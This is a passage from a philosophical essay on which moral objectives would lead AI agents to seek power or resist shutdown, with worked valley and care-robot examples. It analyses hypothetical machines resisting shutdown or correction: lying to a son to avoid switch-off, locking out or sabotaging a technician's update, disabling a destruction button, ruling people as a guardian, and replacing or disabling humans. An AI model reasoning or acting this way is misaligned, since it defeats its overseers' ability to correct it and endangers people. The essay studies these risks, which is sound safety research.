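and for larger groups it could add up the gaps between every pair. In the valley, shutdown and the painless end tie for first place, since both leave no gap. Parfit (1991), in *Equality or priority*, calls this kind of problem the levelling-down objection. If equality has value in itself, a world where everyone is equally badly off is in one respect better than a world where some people are better off than others, which most people find hard to accept.

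Few egalitarians care about equality alone, so a more plausible objective is the total minus λ times the gap, where λ sets how much inequality matters. If λ is below 3/11, the boom ranks first. If it is between 3/11 and 1, shared gains rank first. If it is above 1, shutdown is strictly the best of the ten outcomes, so the objective is then a minority objective based on a recognizable moral idea.

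However, shutdown achieves equality by levelling down. Compared with shared gains, it takes five units from Ana and gives Ben nothing. An egalitarian who denies that levelling down is an improvement overall has to keep λ at 1 or below, and then shutdown is never strictly best in this example. Equality also tends not to last. If Ana's crops do better than Ben's next year, the gap reopens, which is a reason to keep the machine running if it could close the gap again.

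The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism* (2002) also covers views that people should relate as equals or have equal social status. An objective based on these views would restrain a machine from dominating people only if it counted the machine's own standing too, because a machine that ruled Ana and Ben alike would leave them equal to each other.

### Enough for everyone

According to *sufficientarianism*, what matters is that everyone has enough. If t is the threshold, the objective is

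V(x) = −(max(0, t − w₁(x)) + max(0, t − w₂(x)) + …)

Each term is how far a person falls short of the threshold, or zero for anyone at or above it. With a threshold of 4, shutdown and shared gains tie for best. The five extra units Ana would get from shared gains have no value by this measure, and neither does any power that would serve only to produce them. An agent with this objective can fully pursue the best result, which is reached once no one is below the threshold, whereas a satisficing agent settles for less than its objective's best.

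The tie depends on both outcomes being certain. Suppose that after a shutdown there is a 1 per cent chance that the well fails and both people die, leaving a shortfall of 8, so the expected shortfall is 0.08. If the machine stays on, provides shared gains and cuts the risk to 0.1 per cent, the expected shortfall is 0.008, and staying on is strictly better. A second pump might bring it down to 0.0008. Each further safeguard helps less than the one before, but it still helps as long as any risk remains, and both safeguards and the resources to build them are forms of power.

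Sufficiency therefore removes the incentive to keep improving lives, but not the incentive to protect them. That incentive is weak when the risks are small, so a modest drawback to running the machine could outweigh it. If the well is safe and a running machine has a 1 per cent chance of poisoning it, shutting the machine down is best.

A version of Smart's problem returns if the formula covers everyone who will ever live. A child who is never born cannot fall below the threshold, so if some children might have too little, the machine can reduce the expected shortfall by preventing births.

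### Benefits and harms to particular people

On *person-affecting* views, an outcome can be better or worse only by being better or worse for particular people, and creating a happy person does not improve the world. A simple version is

V(x) = the sum of wᵢ(x) for everyone in N

where N is the set of people who will exist whatever the agent does. Since almost any large action changes which children are born later, N soon contains little more than the people already alive. Thorstad mentions views of this family as one ground for denying that a future without humanity would be a catastrophe.

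In the valley, this objective agrees with the utilitarian one and ranks the boom first. If the machine could also fill the neighbouring valleys with a thousand happy newcomers, doing so would greatly raise the utilitarian total but leave the person-affecting sum unchanged. The person-affecting objective would therefore give the machine no reason to acquire land for the newcomers, although it might still give it a reason to acquire land for Ana and Ben.

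Power is also useful only while it can help someone in N. If Ana and Ben will both be dead within sixty years whatever the machine does, resources that would only become useful in a century have no value. After the last of them dies, every outcome ranks equally, including shutdown, so the machine has no reason to resist or accept shutdown. Many people who find such views attractive also think it is bad to create a miserable life. If the objective includes that judgement, the machine has a reason to stay on and prevent misery among people not yet born.

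### When power is useless

The same comparison decides whether power helps under each of these objectives. Let M be the value of the best outcome that any amount of power could bring about. Suppose that without the agent this outcome arrives and lasts with probability 1 − ε, and that every alternative is worth at least d less. Then shutdown has an expected value of at most

M − εd

Unless ε is zero, some amount of power could improve on that. Power is therefore useless for an outcome-based objective only if the best outcome would come about and stay secure without the agent. Moral objectives rarely meet this condition, because the world contains much illness, poverty and danger that a capable agent could reduce.

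The care robot could meet this condition if the woman's son were switching it off to install a better one. Suppose the old robot now fails to relieve her pain in one hour out of ten, and the new one never fails. With γ at 0.9, staying on is worth 9 points and shutdown is worth 10, so the old robot should let the son reach the switch. It would gain nothing by repairing itself, since the replacement already achieves the maximum. But if the replacement might break down, the old robot again has some use for power, if only to remain available as a spare.

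Shutdown can also be best when the condition is not met. If a machine cares about Ana and Ben but will poison the well by mistake unless it shuts down, it should shut down, even though a more competent machine could do them a lot of good.

An objective that makes shutdown the best outcome may still fail to meet the condition if the agent confuses what is useful with what is rewarding. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* describes how this could happen. Steps towards shutdown are useful to such an agent, and the confusion leads it to treat them as worth taking for their own sake. It may then stay on to keep collecting the reward. For example, a robot might walk up to its off switch, back away and approach it again.

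### The agent's options and other people's

The fourth premise is that pursuing power, as the theorems define it, harms others. POWER measures only what the agent can achieve, not how others are affected. If a robot builds a footbridge and shares it with its neighbours, everyone gains options. For instance, if the robot and its neighbours could each stay in only one place before and can now choose between two, each one's POWER rises from 1/2 to 2/3 under uniform rewards.

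Readers of the theorems sometimes assume without comment that power-seeking harms people. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes instrumental convergence as the idea that a model can best satisfy any objective by gathering power and resources, "including at human expense", because this maximizes return averaged over all possible reward functions. The average explains why an agent would want more options, but it does not establish that the agent must take them from people.

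Thorstad argues that POWER-seeking is compatible with a selfless wish to benefit humanity. An agent might seek power to help people, save the whales or drink green tea. He also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's argument that disempowering people might reduce an agent's options by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

One reply is that a benevolent agent may have a slightly wrong objective. Thorstad quotes an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks, it has induced tumours in every human being to test millions of compounds. Curing cancer is a noble goal, but the objective omits the harm done in pursuing it.

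Thorstad answers that small errors in an agent's values are not enough to make it a threat to humanity. A system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea is misaligned, but hardly dangerous. To threaten humanity, an agent would need to give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or value some other goal so much that achievable amounts of it outweigh that harm. He calls these errors "catastrophic underweighting" and "rapid swamping". He also reports that when he gave the language model GPT-4o Russell's goal, it rejected infecting people with tumours. This is evidence that a model can recognize the moral objection, but much weaker evidence about what an agent would do if it were trained to maximize a numerical score.

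How easily swamping happens depends on the moral theory. Suppose designers subtract a penalty of 1,000,000 whenever the machine overrides Ana and Ben. A utilitarian machine would still override them if doing so let it create more than 100,000 new people with a well-being of 10 each. Under a sufficiency objective that counts only Ana and Ben, overriding them could at most remove their shortfall. If well-being cannot fall below zero, that shortfall can never exceed 8 in the valley, so a penalty of 9 would always be enough. The utilitarian penalty can stop working as the machine grows more capable, even if its objective stays the same.

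Smart's example, unlike Russell's, involves no error. The ruler's objective is what negative utilitarianism prescribes, and the harm follows from that objective. The same is true of a utilitarian agent that replaces people with happier beings. An agent can therefore care about everyone, make no mistake by its own theory, and still take what people need.

*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024) discusses an earlier model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares that makes this transfer of resources explicit. The model divides the universe into regions, and an agent maximizes the sum of its utilities across them. The agent does not mind draining resources from a region it is indifferent to, and it prefers to drain any region whose resources would produce more utility elsewhere. Thorstad objects that many power-seeking theorems concern agents without much moral understanding or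 motivation. But a utilitarian agent, which cares about every region with people in it, would still drain the valley if a unit of energy produced two units of well-being there and three somewhere else. A sufficientarian agent would do so only if the move reduced the total shortfall.

Stavrianos, who worked with Turner as his mentor, studied when one agent's power comes at another's expense. He considered games in which several players act at once and defined a player's POWER as the best expected reward that player could get given how the others play, averaged over the player's possible goals. In a constant-sum game, the players' rewards always add up to the same number c. Stavrianos proved that in such a game

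(sum of the players' POWER) ≥ c

with equality exactly when every player is already making a best response to the others.

Rock-paper-scissors illustrates the theorem. A win scores 1 point, a tie 1/2 and a loss 0, so c is 1. If Ana and the machine both always play rock, either could win by switching to paper, so each has POWER 1 and the sum is 2. If the machine starts to choose at random, it reduces Ana's POWER to 1/2 just by playing better, without taking anything from her. Its POWER stays at 1 because she is still predictable. Once both play at random, each has POWER 1/2 and the sum falls to c.

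Constant-sum games are an extreme case, in which the players' interests conflict completely. At the other extreme, everyone has the same reward function, so a gain for one is a gain for all. *Game-theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, a follow-up to this work, offers only the hypothesis that, between these extremes, the scarcity of POWER depends on how well the agents' goals match. Competition over a resource also doesn't always make a game constant-sum. *Zero sum is a misnomer* points out that the payoffs in game theory are utilities, and that moving resources around without creating any can still change total utility. If the machine runs Ben's dialysis on electricity that Ana would have wasted, Ben gains and Ana loses nothing she cares about.

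An agent's gain in power is therefore a loss to others when the agent takes something scarce that they would have used and gives them less in return. A benevolent objective makes adequate compensation more likely but does not guarantee it, because a machine that serves millions may do more good with Ana's land than she can.

The off switch is a special case because the machine and its owner cannot both have the final say over it. A machine that disables the switch takes an option away from its owner, even if she ends up better off. To that extent, the fourth premise is true of shutdown, where the theorems are strongest. The loss may be small, as when a surgical robot delays shutdown for an hour to finish an operation. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that substantial further assumptions are needed to get from the usefulness of self-preservation to the fear that switching machines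 off will be catastrophically difficult. Thorstad writes that it would be enough to assume that agents regard disempowering all of humanity as necessary for avoiding shutdown. Whether agents would believe this depends partly on how often people want to switch them off. A machine whose owners are content to leave it running can stay on without taking anything from them.

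## Duties and virtues that govern the agent's own conduct

A common criticism of theories that judge acts only by their outcomes is that they leave an agent free to use any means, since they hold that the right act is the one that promotes the good and so rule out no act on principle alone (Cummiskey, 2020, *Consequentialism*). Deontological theories hold instead that some acts, such as lying or breaking a promise, are wrong in themselves. Virtue ethics starts from the character of the person who acts. The third premise requires duties and virtues to fit the format of the objectives that the theorems count, but it is less clear that they do, because both concern the agent's own conduct.

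### Promoting honesty and honouring it

The philosopher Philip Pettit distinguishes two ways of responding to a value. An agent *promotes* honesty by bringing about as much of it as possible, and *honours* honesty by being honest in its own conduct. Robert Nozick drew a similar contrast for rights in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). People who treat respect for rights as a goal try to minimize total violations, so they may violate one person's rights to prevent several other violations. Treating rights as *side-constraints* instead means never violating them oneself, even if others then commit more violations.

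Suppose the care robot's maker sends a technician with an update that will make the robot tell the woman 1,000 lies about the maker's products over the next year. If the robot avoids the update, the maker will send her a second robot that tells the same lies. The table shows five things the robot could do.

| What the robot does today | Its lies today | Its lies later | The second robot's lies |
|---|---|---|---|
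| Lets the technician in | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Tells him the update is already installed | 1 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Locks the door | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Wrecks the maker's computers, destroying the update | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An objective of minimizing all lies favours wrecking the computers, because then nobody lies. It rewards control over what others say and sets no limit on that control. The robot could go on to screen the woman's post and telephone calls, or end lying permanently by killing everyone who can speak.

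If the objective counts only the robot's own lies, locking the door, switching itself off and wrecking the computers tie for best. But if the robot's only options were to let the technician in or lie to him, lying would be better, because one lie is fewer than 1,000. D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, cites several philosophers who defend duties of this form, which require an agent to commit a few wrongs now to avoid committing more later. A stricter version requires the agent to minimize its future wrongs without committing any in the process. That version favours locking the door over letting the technician in, but forbids lying to him.

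A duty not to lie now rules out only the lie to the technician. The robot can always comply by saying nothing, so it needs no power to do its duty, and the duty gives it no reason to stay switched on. But the duty does not forbid wrecking the computers, so the robot could still wreck them for some other reason without violating it.

Other duties give an agent a use for power, even if it honours them rather than promoting them. If the robot has promised to fetch the woman's medicine tomorrow, it can keep its word only if it is still running and has a charged battery. This reason to stay on ends when she has her medicine. A standing duty to help people in need would give the robot a reason to stay on for as long as anyone needed help.

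### Honesty as a virtue

D'Alessandro remarks that no widely accepted formulation of virtue ethics yields straightforward predictions about safety. One difficulty is that a designer could turn the same virtue into very different objectives.

An obvious way to score honesty is to give the robot one point for each step at which it answers honestly. Suppose the woman's son asks whether the robot has a fault, and will switch it off at once if it admits to one. If it denies having one, it loses the point for that step but can answer honestly at every later step. With γ at 0.9, the honest answer is worth 1 point and the lie is worth 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 points. A robot that maximizes its own honesty over time therefore lies to avoid being switched off.

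A penalty for lying helps only if it is large enough. If the robot loses *p* points for a lie, lying is worth 9 − *p*, so honesty is better when *p* is more than 8. With γ at 0.99, the penalty has to be more than 98. Whatever penalty the designer chooses, a sufficiently patient robot will still lie.

If an agent simply acts honestly now, it compares the answers it could give and chooses a truthful one, without considering how many truthful answers it could give next year. This is closer to what people ordinarily mean by an honest person, who would not lie now so that she could keep telling the truth later.

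Even so, a virtue is a settled trait, and an honest agent would presumably care about remaining honest. It might resist changes to its character, much as Omohundro's book-loving agent resists becoming a book-burner. Honesty would forbid deceiving people to prevent such changes, but not locking them out. Most lists of virtues also include benevolence. A benevolent agent wants others to do well, so it has some of the same uses for power as an agent that promotes welfare.

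### Duties as rankings of outcomes

Some philosophers, including James Dreier and Douglas Portmore, argue that one can restate a moral theory's duties as a ranking of outcomes, which is called *consequentializing* the theory. The ranking lets the value of an outcome depend on who is acting and when. In an example from *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, an absolute ban on lying becomes, roughly, the claim that each agent should assign infinite disvalue to her own lies. Dreier claims that every plausible moral view has a consequentialist equivalent under which the same acts are right and wrong.

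Even if Dreier is right, it does not follow that the theorems cover duties. The theorems require an objective that assigns ordinary numbers and stays fixed while the agent acts, and not every ranking does both.

Duties that concern only the agent's own conduct are fairly easy to express in a reward function. A robot's reward function applies only to that robot, so it can penalize the robot's lies without penalizing anyone else's, as long as the state of the environment records who lied. Without such a record, the duty becomes a history-based objective, which scores sequences of actions and observations.

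Dependence on time is harder to accommodate. If every lie the robot tells carries a penalty of L points, then a lie today that prevents five tomorrow reduces the total penalty by 5γL − L. This is positive whenever γ is above 1/5, so any reasonably patient robot will tell the lie. To forbid it, today's ranking must place one lie today below five tomorrow, and tomorrow's ranking must place one lie tomorrow below five the day after. A single reward function could do this if the penalty fell tenfold each day. But after ten days the penalty would be a ten-billionth of its original size, and almost any other reward would outweigh it.

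Giving lies infinite disvalue creates a different problem. Any act that carries some chance of a lie then has an expected value of minus infinity, however small the chance. All such acts tie, so the robot has no basis for preferring a one-in-a-billion risk of lying to a certain lie. The robot could instead rank acts by their expected number of lies and use other values only to break ties. But when outcomes are uncertain, no real-valued utility function can represent that ordering.

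In *Consequentialize This*, Brown (2011) argues that some moral theories cannot be consequentialized. He divides consequentialism into three conditions, which he calls agent neutrality, no moral dilemmas and dominance, and describes theories that violate each. The second condition rules out situations in which every available act is wrong, as when the robot has promised its only spare battery to two people. A ranking of finitely many options always has at least one at the top, so at least one act must be right under any theory that defines right acts as the highest-ranked ones.

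A theory that maximizes one fixed ranking also has to give consistent verdicts across choices. Many people would say that the robot may keep its spare battery or use it to heat one neighbour's house. If the battery could heat two houses just as easily, they would say that the robot may still keep it, but may not heat only one. With two options, keeping the battery and heating one house rank equally, but with three, keeping it ranks higher than heating one house, so no single ranking fits both verdicts.

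In *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View*, Howard disagrees with Brown about agent neutrality. He defends *de se* consequentialism, on which constraints on an agent's own conduct are logically consistent with value that is the same for everyone. This dispute matters more for classifying moral theories than for the power-seeking theorems, since a reward function can already single out the agent it belongs to.

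Whether the theorems cover a duty therefore depends on its form.

| Form of the duty | Whether the theorems cover it |
|---|---|
| Minimize everyone's lies | Yes, if states record how many lies people tell |
| Minimize one's own lies over time | Yes, if states also record who told them |
| Do not lie now, whatever follows | Not as a single objective with a fixed penalty for each lie |
| Avoid lies first, and use other values to break ties | Not as a utility function, once chance plays a part |
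| A set of duties that allows moral dilemmas | No, because no ranking matches its verdicts |

Duties to minimize something are the most likely to satisfy the third premise, and they also tend to give an agent more use for power. Duties about what to do now are harder to fit into the theorems' format.

### The options a duty leaves open

An agent with a duty may still seek power even if the theorems do not cover that duty. Most duties only forbid some acts, so the agent's other aims determine its choice among the rest, and the counting argument applies to that choice.

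In the ten-outcome example, a duty might forbid three of the nine running outcomes, perhaps because the agent could reach them only by deceiving or injuring people. Seven outcomes remain, and the agent is running in six of them. If its other aims assign seven different values to these outcomes, running is best in six assignments out of seven. The share that favours running falls only from 90 per cent to about 86 per cent. In general, if a duty forbids *k* of the nine running outcomes, the share is

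(9 − k)/(10 − k)

A duty would have to forbid eight of the nine to bring this share down to one-half. In larger environments, prohibitions have even less effect on the share. If there are 1,000 running outcomes and a duty forbids 99 per cent of them, ten remain, and running is still best in about 91 per cent of assignments. A duty can also raise the share. An agent's promise never to leave the woman alone, for example, forbids shutdown, leaving only running outcomes.

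But the argument's conclusion is about seeking power at other people's expense, and this share measures only whether the agent keeps running. Suppose the three forbidden outcomes are the only ones in which the agent takes land, money or freedom from people. Without the duty, three assignments in ten favour one of these outcomes. An agent bound by the duty never chooses them, although it will usually keep running. A set of prohibitions that covers all the harmful ways of gaining power can therefore block the conclusion while hardly changing the share.

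In *Absolutist AI*, Barrington (2023) recommends absolute constraints for a similar reason. If a machine concludes that it should kill millions of innocent people, its designers should suspect that its values are wrong. They might think, for instance, that there is a one-in-a-million chance that they would ever want such an act, and a one-in-a-hundred chance that the machine's values are wrong in a way that leads it to this conclusion. On these numbers, a machine that reaches the conclusion is about 10,000 times as likely to have the wrong values as to have understood what its designers want, so they lose almost nothing by banning the act.

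An absolute ban on killing also holds where creating enough happy new beings would outweigh a large penalty. A machine with such a ban could accept that replacing people with these beings would produce more well-being and still not do it. Barrington prefers this to training the machine to believe that humans are worth more than any number of such beings. If that belief were false, the machine might give it up in response to evidence, or keep it and draw other false and dangerous conclusions from it.

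One design he proposes closely resembles the calculation above. A *maximizer* suggests the acts that would earn the most reward, and a *vetoer* refuses to perform any that pose an unacceptable risk of violating a duty. The maximizer can affect the world only through its suggestions, so it learns not to suggest acts that would be vetoed. It also has a reason to look for loopholes. For example, a machine forbidden to kill people could make their lives so miserable that they kill themselves.

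A duty to accept a shutdown order changes the count much more. Once the owner gives the order, the duty forbids all nine running outcomes and leaves only shutdown. Swapping the values the agent assigns to the outcomes then does not change what it does, as with Turner and Tadepalli's rule that always chooses death in *Pac-Man*.

Before the order, however, all ten outcomes are still open. An agent whose other aims favour running has a reason to prevent the order, perhaps by cutting the wire to the button, and doing so would not disobey any order. Barrington therefore adds a second duty, not to interfere with the button being pressed. The agent may still prefer that nobody presses it, but it must not act on that preference. The protection depends on how interference is defined. If the definition leaves out persuasion, for instance, the agent could still convince its owner that shutdown would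 be dangerous.

### Duties under risk

A duty not to kill clearly forbids an act that will certainly kill someone, but most acts carry only some risk of doing so. If the duty forbids any such risk, it forbids nearly everything, including driving to the shops. D'Alessandro points out that a machine under such a rule could not act at all.

MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The paralysis argument*, derive a similar result from duties that are not absolute. They rely on two principles that many deontologists accept: the reasons against doing harm are stronger than the reasons against allowing it, and stronger than the reasons for doing good.

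Everyday acts have many distant effects that people usually don't notice. A drive to the supermarket slightly delays other drivers, some of whom will conceive a child that day. A delay of a few milliseconds can change which of about 200 million sperm fertilizes the egg, and so which child is born. That child and the child's descendants will harm some people and benefit others. The driver cannot foresee these effects and has no reason to expect more benefit than harm.

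MacAskill and Mogensen compare the drive to shaking a box of enchanted dice. Whoever shakes the box wins a dollar, but a low roll saves a life and a high roll kills someone. They think standard deontological views forbid shaking the box, because the chance of saving a life does not make up for the chance of taking one. The same views would then forbid the drive.

A simple model shows why the difference can be large. Each benefit counts as +1, whether the agent causes it or allows it, while each harm counts as −1 if the agent allows it and −*k* if the agent causes it, where *k* is more than 1. If driving indirectly causes N harms and N benefits, it scores N − kN, while staying at home and allowing just as many of each scores N − N = 0. With N at 100 and *k* at 2, driving scores −100, and the benefit of getting the milk is unlikely to outweigh that.

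For a machine, the closest thing to staying at home is to do nothing or switch itself off. If the argument is sound, a machine with ordinary deontological duties would have a strong reason to accept shutdown. But MacAskill and Mogensen regard the conclusion as absurd. They think deontologists can best avoid it by accepting a highly demanding duty to benefit others, with a focus on the very long-term future. A machine with that duty would have many of the same uses for power as a utilitarian machine.

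It is also doubtful that doing nothing avoids causing harm. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the argument mentions the objection that people who freeze in place still affect the far future, and so do not merely allow what happens. MacAskill and Mogensen are sceptical of this objection, but it has some force for the care robot. If the robot switches itself off, the woman's son will have to drive over more often, and his trips will also alter the traffic.

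Unruh (2023), in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*, offers a narrower reply to the paralysis argument. As D'Alessandro reports it, her view is that doing harm is worse than allowing it only when the agent's behaviour increases someone's risk of harm, judged beforehand. The drive's unforeseeable effects do not make any particular person more likely to suffer, so they do not count against it. Threatening someone who reaches for the off switch clearly does increase that person's risk. D'Alessandro thinks Unruh's reply is correct, and it would allow a machine to act without giving it a duty to shape the far future.

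*Deontology, the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism* is more dismissive. It argues that deontologists are committed to paralysis only if they are committed to *anti-natalism*, the view that having children is wrong, which most of them reject. It adds that concern for the long-term future does not avoid paralysis, because by the argument's own reasoning, an act that makes a long human future more likely leads to so much harm that it is almost certainly impermissible.

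A designer could permit acts whose chance of violating a duty is below some threshold, such as 2 per cent, instead of forbidding all risk. Below the threshold, the machine would weigh risks against benefits, which the duty was supposed to prevent. Small risks also add up. If a machine takes over a power grid in 100 steps, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of killing someone, every step is permissible, but the chance of at least one death is about 63 per cent. D'Alessandro adds that a threshold gives no guidance when every option exceeds it. A machine forced to cause either a thousand deaths or human extinction needs a rule that ranks extinction as worse.

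Barrington tries to solve these problems by rounding the expected severity of the violation instead of the probability. If killing one person has a weight of −1 and the machine rounds to the nearest tenth, a 1 per cent chance of killing one person comes to −0.01, which rounds to zero. A 1 per cent chance of killing a thousand people comes to −10, which rounding leaves unchanged. The machine first narrows its options to the acts with the least severe rounded violation, then uses ordinary value to choose among them. To stop it from splitting one large risk into many small ones, Barrington suggests that it round more finely after it has taken some risk.

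An agent that follows this rule does not maximize expected utility. Barrington shows this with the case of Ronnie, who has a duty not to kill but no duty to save lives. Ronnie points a revolver at Amber, knowing that one of its 100 chambers is loaded. If the loaded chamber is next, pulling the trigger will kill her but save many other people. If an empty chamber is next, pulling it will only frighten her. If Ronnie knew which kind of chamber was next, he should not pull the trigger in either case, because he would either kill Amber or frighten her for nothing. But he doesn't know. If a 1 per cent risk of killing one person rounds to zero and enough lives are at stake, he should pull the trigger. An expected-utility maximizer that would refuse in both cases if it knew which kind of chamber was next would also refuse when it didn't know.

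Tarsney's results therefore do not apply to such an agent, because they assume that agents maximize expected utility. But when violations round to zero, the agent still chooses the act with the highest expected value. If nothing else distinguishes the permitted outcomes, swapping their values changes the agent's choice, and the count applies to those outcomes as before.

### Could a harm-averse machine endanger people?

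D'Alessandro concludes that a machine with deontological duties might not be safe. He distinguishes moral alignment from safety. A machine is *morally aligned* only if rules with a good claim to be moral largely guide its behaviour, and it is *safe* if it does not unduly harm or endanger humans. A machine could have either property without the other.

His main example starts from the principle that reasons against harming are much stronger than reasons for benefiting. Creating a person leads to both pains and pleasures. If causing pain is permissible only when the benefits are dramatically greater, and most lives do not meet that standard, then creating people is wrong. A machine that accepted this might only refuse to help create anyone. But if it also had a duty to minimize its own future wrongs, it might have to account for the risk that people would use it to settle other galaxies or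 mass-produce digital minds. Disabling about 10^10 people now could then seem much better than helping to create 10^23 or more later.

A machine could also care whether others follow its rules, and might then try to persuade people to stop having children, which most deontological theories would permit. It might need to convince only a few leaders. D'Alessandro argues that extinction would still be a tragedy if people chose it under pressure from a superhumanly persuasive machine.

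One of the paper's referees asked whether a machine with such duties would shut itself down. D'Alessandro replies that designers might have removed its ability to do so after earlier systems kept switching themselves off. The machine might also expect the designers to replace it with a compliant successor, and regard that successor's acts as its own. These replies show that the danger is possible, but only if the machine accepts the argument against having children and tries to minimize wrongs, whether its own or other people's. If it only had a duty not to help create people now, it could refuse each request as it came and would have no reason to disable anyone.

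Other versions of deontology fail for different reasons. *Contractualism* holds that an act is wrong if it violates principles that nobody could reasonably reject. A machine certain of its own moral principles might dismiss human objections to them as unreasonable. Some deontologists deny that the number of people harmed matters in itself, and one proposal is to decide which group to save by flipping a coin weighted by group size. If the choice were between human extinction and losing half the population, extinction would still have a one-in-three chance.

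A reader of an excerpt that D'Alessandro posted online took the criticism further. The reader saw deontological rules as shortcuts that work in the situations people usually face. A very capable machine would encounter many unusual situations and be good at finding loopholes, so the reader suspected that well-implemented deontology would be more dangerous than well-implemented utilitarianism. D'Alessandro agreed that powerful machines are prone to exploit the wording of rules, and that many of the risks would be smaller for a weak machine with few available actions.

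The comparison with utilitarianism is less convincing. A utilitarian machine doesn't need a loophole to replace people with happier beings, but a machine with a duty not to kill does, and its designers can try to close the loopholes they foresee.

In the same discussions, D'Alessandro linked proposals for machines that respect people's "boundaries" to the libertarian tradition of Nozick. Libertarian deontology centres on self-ownership and on duties not to use or subjugate people without their consent. D'Alessandro thinks it may avoid some of the problems with the other versions, because creating people may not violate these duties. It also comes closer than a duty of honesty to forbidding the kind of power that harms others. But it may permit a machine to buy up all of a scarce necessity and refuse to sell it at a price people can afford. Many libertarians would limit property rights in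 such a case, though D'Alessandro finds it unclear which of their principles would justify this.

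## Values that limit power or require deference

Libertarian duties let a machine gain great power as long as it pays for what it takes. Other values are about power itself, and objectives built on them seem the most likely to favour shutdown. Some of these values are old moral ideals, such as not living at another person's mercy, while others are devices that engineers invented to keep machines under control and have little to do with right and wrong.

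### Freedom as non-domination

Philip Pettit, who also distinguished promoting a value from honouring it, holds that people are free when nobody has the power to interfere with them at will, a condition he calls *non-domination*. On this view, a slave whose kindly master never gives an order is still unfree, because the master could start giving orders at any time. Likewise, a machine that runs the valley's water supply and clinic dominates Ana and Ben if nobody can overrule it, even if it always does what they want.

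Suppose a non-domination objective aims to have as few people as possible under anyone's unchecked power, and only the machine could have such power over Ana and Ben. If the machine is beyond their control in all nine running outcomes, shutdown is strictly best, so this is a minority objective. But if Ana and Ben can switch the machine off whenever they like in one of the nine, that outcome ties with shutdown, because the machine's power over them is no longer unchecked. Non-domination therefore gives a machine a reason to stay answerable to people, which it can do while running.

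The ideal is harder to apply when other people are dangerous too. Suppose three armed neighbours move in. Each could seize Ana's or Ben's land at any time, but their weapons keep them safe from one another. The machine can either shut down or become a guardian that takes all the weapons and rules the five people for their own protection.

| | People under someone's unchecked power | Pairs in which one party has unchecked power over the other |
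|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | 2 | 6 |
| Guardian | 5 | 5 |

A machine that minimizes the number of dominated people shuts down, and one that minimizes the number of dominating relationships takes over. Both goals are reasonable readings of the same ideal, and a designer could easily pick one without noticing that the other leads to the opposite action. Destroying the weapons and then shutting down would do better on both measures. But the neighbours could make new weapons, so the machine would have a reason to keep running and watch them.

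A machine that honours non-domination never holds unchecked power over anyone, whatever others do. This rules out the guardian under either count, and the machine can comply without acquiring any power. The drawback is that Ana and Ben may remain at their neighbours' mercy even when the machine could have rescued them. It could still help in ways that leave it answerable, for instance by guarding their houses while they keep control of its switch.

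### Objectives that maximize human empowerment

A machine could also be scored on how much people are able to do. Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani proposed in 2017 that a machine should maximize a person's information-theoretic empowerment, the older measure of control that Turner and colleagues set aside in favour of POWER. This is attractive because the machine doesn't need to know the person's goals. In 2020, Du and colleagues used an approximation of empowerment to train assistants that help people without inferring what they want. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that information-theoretic empowerment is not clearly connected to whether people can attain their goals.

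Helping one person in this way can weaken another. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) built grid worlds in which an assistant moves boxes to help a user while a bystander pursues their own goals. They counted the bystander as disempowered if the bystander's actions had less influence on later states than under a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. The bystander was disempowered in 27 to 96 per cent of the generated environments, depending on the conditions. The rate varied greatly with the assistant's objective even with the same layouts, and more capable assistants did not always do more harm.

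Heitzig and Potham's objective covers everyone affected and measures power by the goals people can attain. Let C₁, C₂ and so on be the discounted probabilities that a person would attain each possible goal if she pursued it. With the parameter value that the paper suggests, her power in bits is

I = log₂(C₁² + C₂² + …)

If she can choose with certainty among *k* goals, this comes to log₂ *k*. The power of the whole group is

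P = −log₂(2^(−ξI₁) + 2^(−ξI₂) + …)

where I₁, I₂ and so on are the powers of different people and ξ sets how strongly the objective protects the weakest. When ξ is 2, for example, no gain to three people who start with one bit each can make up for taking a fourth person from one bit to none.

Suppose that if the machine shuts down, Ana and Ben can each attain any of four goals. With shared gains, Ana can attain any of eight and Ben any of four. With the boom, Ana can attain any of sixteen and Ben only one. When ξ is 1, P is 1 for shutdown, about 1.4 for shared gains and about −0.1 for the boom. Under this objective, the machine should therefore keep running and share the gains. It should shut down only if people can do more without it.

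Heitzig and Potham reach a similar result for off switches. In their model, the machine usually lets a person pause it, unless pauses or destruction are too likely or the person would lose too much power while it is off. But for most parameter values, it disables a button that would destroy it, because destruction would permanently end its help. Shutdown in the ten-outcome example is also permanent, so even a machine that values human power may resist it.

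The guardian also fares better under this objective than under Pettit's ideal, because the measure takes the machine's expected behaviour as given. If a guardian reliably grants any of sixteen requests, each person has four bits of power, even though the guardian could refuse them all tomorrow. To discourage dependence, Heitzig and Potham suggest making the machine assume a small chance that it will start acting at random or even minimizing human power.

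Suppose a hostile guardian would leave a person only one attainable goal. Under a version of the paper's averaging rule, which gives extra weight to bad cases, a 1 per cent chance that the guardian turns hostile reduces her four bits to about 3.8, and a 10 per cent chance reduces them to about 2.7. If she can attain eight goals unaided, she has three bits without the guardian. The machine would therefore prefer her to depend on the guardian if the chance is 1 per cent, but to be independent if it is 10 per cent.

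An error about whom to count could be much worse. If the sum includes only living people, killing Ben after the boom leaves Ana with four bits and raises P from −0.1 to 4, the highest value of any outcome. If Ben stays in the sum as a person with no power, killing him does not produce this gain. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that deciding who counts as human may be a problem for their approach and call for independent attempts to break it.

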